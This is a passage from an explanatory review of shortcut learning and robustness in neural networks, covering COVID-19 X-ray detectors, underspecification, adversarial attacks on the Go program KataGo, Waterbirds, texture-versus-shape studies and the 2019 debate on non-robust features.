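Some misleading cues also help a network at a new hospital. If men make up more of the COVID-19 patients at both the old and new hospitals, a network that can recognise a patient's sex will score better at both. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance, and that a good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts.

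It isn't clear that any patient was misdiagnosed as a result. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, there was evidence that several hospitals had deployed one such detector, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used these models clinically, since they usually relied on laboratory tests.

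### How common such failures are

Researchers examined these detectors because they suspected a fault, so we can't estimate a failure rate from these cases. An estimate would require a representative sample of the systems in use, including those nobody suspects. Published cases also differ in how firmly they establish the cause of a failure. Zech's team varied the suspected cue and DeGrave's team swapped it between images, whereas a report that only compares two scores doesn't establish the cause.

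In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two groups of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the first group and 0.67 for the second, which included X-rays taken up to almost a year after the first group's. The patients, the virus and the hospital's routines could all have changed in that time.

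*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks designed to respond to a single cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 cases in a collection from the rest, that cue is available as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

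One commercial program for detecting pneumonia also did well on real patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) reports a test on 948 emergency patients with shortness of breath, many of them seen in the first months of the pandemic. The program reached an AUC of 0.923 against the judgement of two radiologists. It flagged 95.4% of the patients with signs of pneumonia, but also 34% of those without.

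Whether that is good enough depends on where a hospital uses the program. In the emergency departments, where more than half of the patients had signs of pneumonia, 80% of the program's alarms were correct. With the same error rates in a population like Indiana's, where 1% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. This change in how common the disease is, called label shift, can make a program useless for screening even if its error rates stay the same.

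Removing a suspected cue can help too. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained to ignore whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better than a standard classifier on data from outside hospitals. But the problem persists. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason.

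### Networks that differ only by chance

In the hospital cases, relying on the wrong cue improved accuracy on the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a failure that can occur even when a wrong cue brings no such improvement. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data. Which of these networks a developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the parameters' starting values.

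They illustrate the idea with an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

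D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ImageNet's test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the original pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, pairs of copies disagreed on about half of the pictures on average.

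Underspecification explains why the copies differed, but little of the drop they shared. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and a better random seed would have recovered only a few of them.

Ten networks for detecting eye disease, identical except for the seed used in fine-tuning, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test, and this was unlikely to be due to chance. Among ten networks for skin conditions, however, the differences could plausibly be due to chance for three of the four skin types examined. Both sets of networks were designed for real use but tested in the laboratory, so the results show possible failures rather than ones observed in clinics.

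The seed also affected how far language models relied on stereotypes. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a version associated a job with women and the actual share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) found that small digit classifiers trained with different seeds also differed widely in accuracy once a misleading coloured pixel was removed.

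Developers who test a single trained network can miss a problem that would appear in a network from another run of the same training program. DeGrave's team audited hundreds of COVID-19 detectors for this reason, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo, used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own side of the games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

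One opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Giving KataGo more time helped only partly. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran 10 million search steps before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

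The opponent was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. Its strategy was simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used ring strategies to beat several other leading programs.

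Players could reproduce KataGo's failure at will, which is more direct evidence of a weakness than a drop in average accuracy. But these cases don't show how often KataGo would fail in normal play. It had been in wide use since 2019, and the team knew of no earlier player who had exploited the weakness.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lacks the convolutional network's built-in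 focus on small neighbourhoods of the board. The table shows how new attacks performed against each defence. More search steps make a program stronger.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
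| After nine rounds | Long ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, where the original KataGo had lost almost every game. The transformer's defeats are evidence against the explanation that convolutional networks judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

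People see only slight differences between the rings in these attacks and find them all about equally easy to defend against. After nine rounds of training, the program had learned to beat every earlier version of the ring, but it still lost to the next one.

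## Experiments that plant misleading cues

Researchers discovered the accidental cue in X-rays, which revealed the hospital they came from, only after networks had learned it. Experimenters have more control when they plant a cue themselves. They choose a feature that is easy to learn, such as a colour or a background, and make it accompany the label in most of the training examples, then break or reverse that link in the test examples. Accuracy falls on the test examples if the network learned the cue instead of the intended feature.

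### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then switched a random quarter of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they assigned a colour, red or green, to each label and coloured the digits. A digit's colour matches its label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

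A small network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, where random guessing would score 50%. Using colour alone would score about 85% on the training data and 10% on the test data. A network trained on the same pictures in grey scored 73.0% on the test data, close to the 75% limit, so the digits were easy enough to learn.

In training, however, colour predicted the label better than the digit did. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for the digit and one for the colour. Even without a neural network, the rule that minimises the training loss is wrong 90% of the time once the colours flip. Colored MNIST therefore can't show whether networks favour easy cues over more predictive ones.

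### Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds dataset, the intended feature, the bird, is a better clue to the label than the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups, by type of bird and background. Group sizes marked "about" are calculated from those percentages.

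| Bird | Background | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | about 3,500 |
| Waterbird | Water | about 1,060 |
| Landbird | Water | about 180 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the mix of groups in training, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group it handled worst) was 60.0%. The average can stay high despite such failures because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting every one of them wrong would lower it by little more than a percentage point.

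The network had classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network was apparently using almost nothing but the background. Another network was also trained for one pass, but to lower the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 86.0% on its worst group, so the pictures did contain enough information to recognise the birds.

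### A ladder of decision rules

In their 2020 paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues arrange the rules a network might learn by how demanding a test each one passes. Applied to Waterbirds, their ladder looks like this:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | New pictures with the backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every bird a waterbird | Fails | Fails | Fails |
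| Memorise the training pictures (overfitted) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Go by the background (shortcut) | Mostly passes | Mostly passes | Fails |
| Go by the bird (intended) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The usual test barely distinguishes a model that uses the shortcut from one that uses the intended rule. Researchers who plant a cue can build the test in the last column, which distinguishes the two models better.

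Which rule counts as intended depends on what people want. In the star-and-moon example, shape and position predicted the training labels equally well, so it is hard to say that the network learned the wrong rule. That is easier to say of a network that relies on the background in Waterbirds, because about 240 training pictures contradict the background rule. A real network can also be on two rungs at once. Sagawa's network seems to have used the background for most pictures and memorised many of the exceptions.

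### Texture and shape

A picture can also contain two cues that point to different answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and convolutional networks (CNNs) classify each one into one of 16 categories. They told the people that there was no right answer.

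Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks were trained on ImageNet.

The training pictures seemed to matter more than the design of the network. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Overall shape is hardly needed to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. On the repainted pictures, the patch network's figure was 10.0%. These results don't show whether a stronger preference for shape also makes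 a network more robust.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the 2018 team tested the idea, accepted by many researchers for years, that CNNs rely on texture where people rely on shape. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture, and it also included colours and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

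The researchers instead removed one cue at a time. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine surface detail. They suppressed an object's overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to break up the object's parts as well. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered photographs. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

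| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy in the 6 × 6 shuffle, even though the small squares still show textures such as elephant skin. A network that relied on texture should have coped, so Burgert's team concludes that ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. Modern training reduced this reliance considerably, and CLIP came very close to people on all three tests, but EfficientNet was as fragile as the basic ResNet-50.

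This method has problems, some of which the team acknowledges. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. Modern training often includes pictures with patches blanked out, so shuffled pictures may have been more familiar to networks trained that way. The test also used mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 pictures are hard to make out. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in pictures from the 2018 test and a new one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement about the 2018 textures was only 0.29. When CNNs could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in 4% of the 2018 pictures and the texture in 21%. The 2018 score is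 a ratio, so it doesn't show how low these percentages are. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

The new test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Ten of its categories are easiest to recognise by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten by texture, such as a strawberry. If the right label is a network's first choice among all its categories, the picture scores 1. If it is the second choice, the picture scores 1/2, and so on. With S as the average score on shapes and T as the average on textures,

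texture preference = T / (S + T)

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old one. Kim's team also tested six larger models: three from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million pictures. All six leaned significantly towards shape on the new test. On the old test, all three DINOv2 models did too, but only one OpenCLIP model did.

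The newest evidence favours the critics. ImageNet-trained CNNs do not seem to rely mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, and recent large vision models lean towards shape. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone. A network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture when they conflict, so the 2018 result may well hold for pictures with conflicting cues. Kim and colleagues also think that Burgert's method doesn't fully account for fine texture. The old test is still in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) repeats that traditional CNNs favour texture, though its results vary greatly between kinds of object.

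### Why training picks the easy cue

Early in training on Waterbirds, gradient descent can lower the loss on 95% of the pictures by training the network to tell water from forest. Once the network gives one of these pictures a score of 0.99 for the right label, the loss on that picture is only 0.01, and learning about beaks and feet would reduce it very little. The other 5% still have a high loss, but they are few enough for a large network to memorise. The 6.7% worst-group accuracy after one pass fits this explanation.

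Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features and neglect more complex ones. Shah and colleagues tested for it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. A single cut-off on the simplest feature separated the two classes. On the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed several cut-offs. Scrambling the simplest feature after training reduced the networks' AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0.

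The networks had ignored every complex feature, although any one of them would have been enough. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all did this, and adding more complex features did not help. Simplicity is harder to define in photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

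A network can also give weight to a shortcut when the intended feature is always right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear classifier in which each feature either supports or opposes the correct label. When every feature supports the correct label in every training example, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Using two cues gives a wider margin than using one, so both get weight. Each feature then adds the square of its magnitude to the classifier's score if it supports the correct label, and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose that a cow's shape counts for 4 and the background for 5. A cow on grass scores 4 + 5 = 9 and is classified correctly. On a beach, the background opposes the correct label, so the cow scores 4 − 5 = −1 and is misclassified, even though shape was always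 right in training.

Networks do not always learn the planted cue first. In Monin's digit pictures, a coloured pixel always indicated the label. Yet in many training runs of a small convolutional network, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before a gap opened. In some runs, no gap opened. The cue that looks easiest to a person may not be easiest for a particular network. A plausible reason for the late gap is that the same kind of network can get about 95% right from the digits alone, and a pixel that always matches the label can still lower the remaining loss.

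### Features that a network has but barely uses

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. A network that relies on the background to classify birds might have no useful features for the birds themselves, or it might have some but give them too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to tell the two apart. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the procedure. The experimenter first trains a network in the ordinary way on the skewed data, then freezes all but the last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small set of pictures in which all groups are equally common. The new layer can only use features that the network already has.

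Retraining the last layer was enough to match or beat the best existing methods on popular benchmarks for misleading cues. The networks had learned features of the intended object, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the misleading features. In large networks trained on ImageNet, the same retraining took a few minutes on one graphics processor and significantly reduced reliance on background and texture.

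Shah's networks, by contrast, behaved as though the complex features did not exist. One likely reason is that networks for Waterbirds are usually pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Keeping a feature for the bird also helps a network classify the exceptions in Waterbirds, whereas Shah's data contained no exceptions.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Retraining on features selected from all the layers raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer also works less well when the rare group itself changes, with worst-group accuracy falling substantially on Colored MNIST.

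### Overlapping words

Language models can learn shortcuts from word overlap. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One easy rule is to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This rule fails on "The cow was chased by the farmer" and "The cow chased the farmer". In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test from pairs like this one. BERT did well on the ordinary test, but on these pairs it usually answered that the second sentence followed. Word overlap was already a good clue in the training data, and the researchers built only the test in which it was misleading.

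Sagawa and colleagues measured a similar effect with negation. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the paid writers often used words such as "never" and "nobody" in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combined a negation word with a second sentence that followed from the first. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the group of pairs where it did worst.

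BERT is old and very small by current standards. Planting a cue in the training data of a current large model would mean retraining it, which few people can afford. Outside researchers therefore mostly test which cues finished models have already learned, as Yang's team did with the open umbrella on a sunny day.

### Cues that nobody planted

Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters had to think of smell before they could control for it, and when they did, the ability disappeared.

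Researchers can plant only cues they have already thought of. Their experiments show that a network can follow such a cue, and how strongly, but not how many others it has learned from ordinary data. Planted cues are also unusually strong. Few natural backgrounds predict an animal as well as the forests and lakes in Waterbirds, so the drop from 97.3% to 60.0% is a poor guide to the size of drops elsewhere. Natural cues can be just as harmful, though. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men were rare. It scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

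The training data alone isn't always enough to tell which cue is misleading. If a coloured pixel and a digit both predict the label perfectly, the same pictures could come from a task about digits or a task about pixels. Someone has to supply the missing information, for instance by changing the pixel and giving the new picture the same label.

Testing one cue at a time can also mislead, because cues can offset each other. In Alavi's linear model, suppose again that a cow's shape has a weight of 4 and grass a weight of 5, and that a fence, which also usually appeared with cows in training, has a weight of 3. A cow on a beach with a fence gets 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, so the classifier is right. If its developers then train it to ignore fences, the same cow gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the classifier is wrong. Alavi reports that deep networks trained on pictures with several planted cues showed the same pattern.

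A network may perform worse on some groups than on others even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that this can happen when every group has the same number of examples, simply because one group is more complex for the network to learn.

Alavi also tried to find unknown cues automatically. A program compared the pictures a network got wrong with those it got right, identified cues that might have caused the errors, and edited them out. When the program could choose from a prepared list that contained the right edits, the retrained networks outperformed methods that rely on group labels, both on Waterbirds and on a similar set of car pictures. When the program had to generate the edits itself, the retrained networks did better than ordinarily trained ones on five of six benchmarks, but worse than with the prepared list.

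## Experiments on tiny perturbations and non-robust features

Unlike the easily visible cues that experimenters planted in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, non-robust features are invisible to people. Researchers therefore study them indirectly, through tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it.

### The discovery and the first explanations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a perturbation that people could hardly see. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, but they found these perturbations by keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels to raise it. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the image, so the effect wasn't just an accident of one training run.

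Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a network's output can jump between two nearly identical inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered almost the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a small picture's 3,072 colour values by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the results. If every value moves by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.5 × 3,072, or about 15. If the values move by 0.01 in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.3. That would explain why networks can tolerate random noise but not a perturbation of the same size chosen to change the output. An attack based on this idea made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

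The attack worked, but the explanation that linearity makes networks vulnerable to it has held up less well. Many networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that their output has one slope within a small region of inputs and another slope in the next region. If linearity were the cause, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of the attack crosses more borders between regions than moving in a random direction.

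Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to overfitting, a shortage of training data or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where every possible boundary between classes might pass close to most inputs. Geometry can't fully explain them, because some networks resist small perturbations fairly well on standard datasets. These explanations all treat adversarial examples as a defect in what the network learned. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that adversarial examples arise because the network has learned something true about the data.

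### Useful and robustly useful features

Their definitions start with two classes. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and rescale each feature f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ above zero

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all the pictures in the distribution. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, δ, of every picture. For some γ above zero,

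E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary pictures, but not once an attacker has altered them. For example, suppose a feature and the label each equal +1 or −1, and they match in 80% of pictures. Their correlation, measured as the average of their product, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can push the feature 1.5 towards the wrong side in every picture, the average falls to 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the feature now indicates the wrong class on average. If the attacker can push it only 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the feature is robust.

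Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which perturbations the definition allows. Researchers mostly use either an L2 limit, which restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or an L∞ limit, which restricts the largest change in any one colour value. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide and belong to ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.009 per value, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in a digital photograph.

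Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that form two clouds of points to see why a network would rely on something so fragile. Suppose that cows centre on +2 for the animal's outline and +0.1 for some faint pattern, while the other class centres on −2 and −0.1. The spread is 1 for the outline and 0.02 for the pattern. The most accurate rule weights each feature by its centre divided by its squared spread, which gives 2 for the outline and 250 for the pattern. A typical cow scores 2 × 2 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. If an attacker lowers the pattern by 0.2, the score falls to 4 − 25 = −21 and the rule misclassifies the cow. Lowering the outline by 0.2 would reduce the score by only 0.4.

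A rule that used only the outline would be right about 97.7% of the time without an attack, and about 96.4% of the time when the attacker can move the outline by 0.2. The rule that uses both features is almost always right without an attack but almost always wrong under one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy without an attack, so it favours the rule that uses both.

In adversarial training, the program first searches for the perturbation of each training picture that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. In the example with two clouds, this treats the faint pattern as if it had a wider spread, which reduces the weight given to that pattern.

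### A training set with fewer non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove non-robust features from real pictures. They began with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed used mostly robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a cat, they took another training picture at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps until it produced almost the same values as the cat picture in the robust network's last layer of features. They labelled the result "cat". What remained of the random picture had no relation to the label, so in theory only the robust network's features were still useful for predicting it.

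They trained a new network on these robustified pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal pictures. As a control, they built a second set by the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under attacks with two L2 limits.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
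| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a partly robust network, so the vulnerability doesn't come from the training method alone. The control set shows that rebuilding pictures in this way isn't enough by itself to produce that effect. But 21.85% is far below 70.90%, and later researchers disagreed about why.

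### A training set that looks mislabelled

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then changed the label to match. A picture labelled "deer" might still look exactly like a cat, so the whole training set would look mislabelled to a person.

They made two such sets. In the random-label set, they chose each picture's wrong class at random. In the shifted-label set, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the other collection, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes.

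| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These results are surprising because a person who learned from the shifted-label set would call every deer a dog and get nearly every normal picture wrong. The network trained on the same mislabeled deer, yet it often classified normal deer correctly. In its training set, only the perturbations on the cat pictures linked the label "deer" to deer.

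The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs of deer. If they were only noise that confused one network, a new network would have learned nothing from them about real deer. The experiment shows that non-robust features exist in ordinary datasets, that they are enough for accuracy well above chance, and that a network can learn them even when the visible content of an image belongs to another class. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and the 43.7% figure doesn't measure how much a normally trained network depends on such features.

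The result also suggests why one perturbation can fool several networks, as it had in 2013. Networks trained on similar data tend to find the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature in one network will reverse it in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

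### The discussion of 2019

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments in August 2019. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

The perturbations might have contained faint traces of robust features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier that could use only ten features he knew to be robust. After training on the random-label set, it got 23.5% of normal pictures right, so some of the success with that set does come from robust features. After training on the shifted-label set, it got only 6.81% right, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted-label set with this problem in mind, and Goh agreed that the result from it was better supported.

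Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when they haven't been perturbed. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test pictures right, then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on normal pictures. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which a new model uses an older model's answers to recover what the older one learned. He also trained a network on pictures of clothing that another network had labelled as digits, and it could read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

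The original team accepted the idea of distillation but said that it supported their case. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green. A second network could learn from that mistake to link green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. If the first network had relied on patterns that were useless for real pictures, the second would have learned nothing useful from it. This is a good answer, though Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is less remarkable than it sounds. The shifted-label set differs in that its visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

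The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He trained one network to attack and ten others of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. He then searched for perturbations that made the attacked network choose a particular wrong class while the other ten still gave the right answer. A feature that predicts the label should affect all eleven networks, so this search avoids such features. The table gives percentages for his perturbations and for those from a standard attack under the same L2 limit. The last two columns show results for new networks, each trained on a shifted-label set built from one kind of perturbation.

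| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct on normal pictures | Gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His perturbations almost always fooled the network they targeted, but they fooled hardly any other network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful from them. It learned to call deer dogs, as a person given the same training data would have. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs in one particular network and don't correspond to anything in the data.

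Nakkiran also showed that such flaws can arise when a network memorises wrong labels. He trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. Once it had memorised almost all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on nearly every test picture.

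Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not be enough to make networks robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, which fits their account of why perturbations transfer. Their claim is narrower than the title of the 2019 paper suggests, and the evidence supports it.

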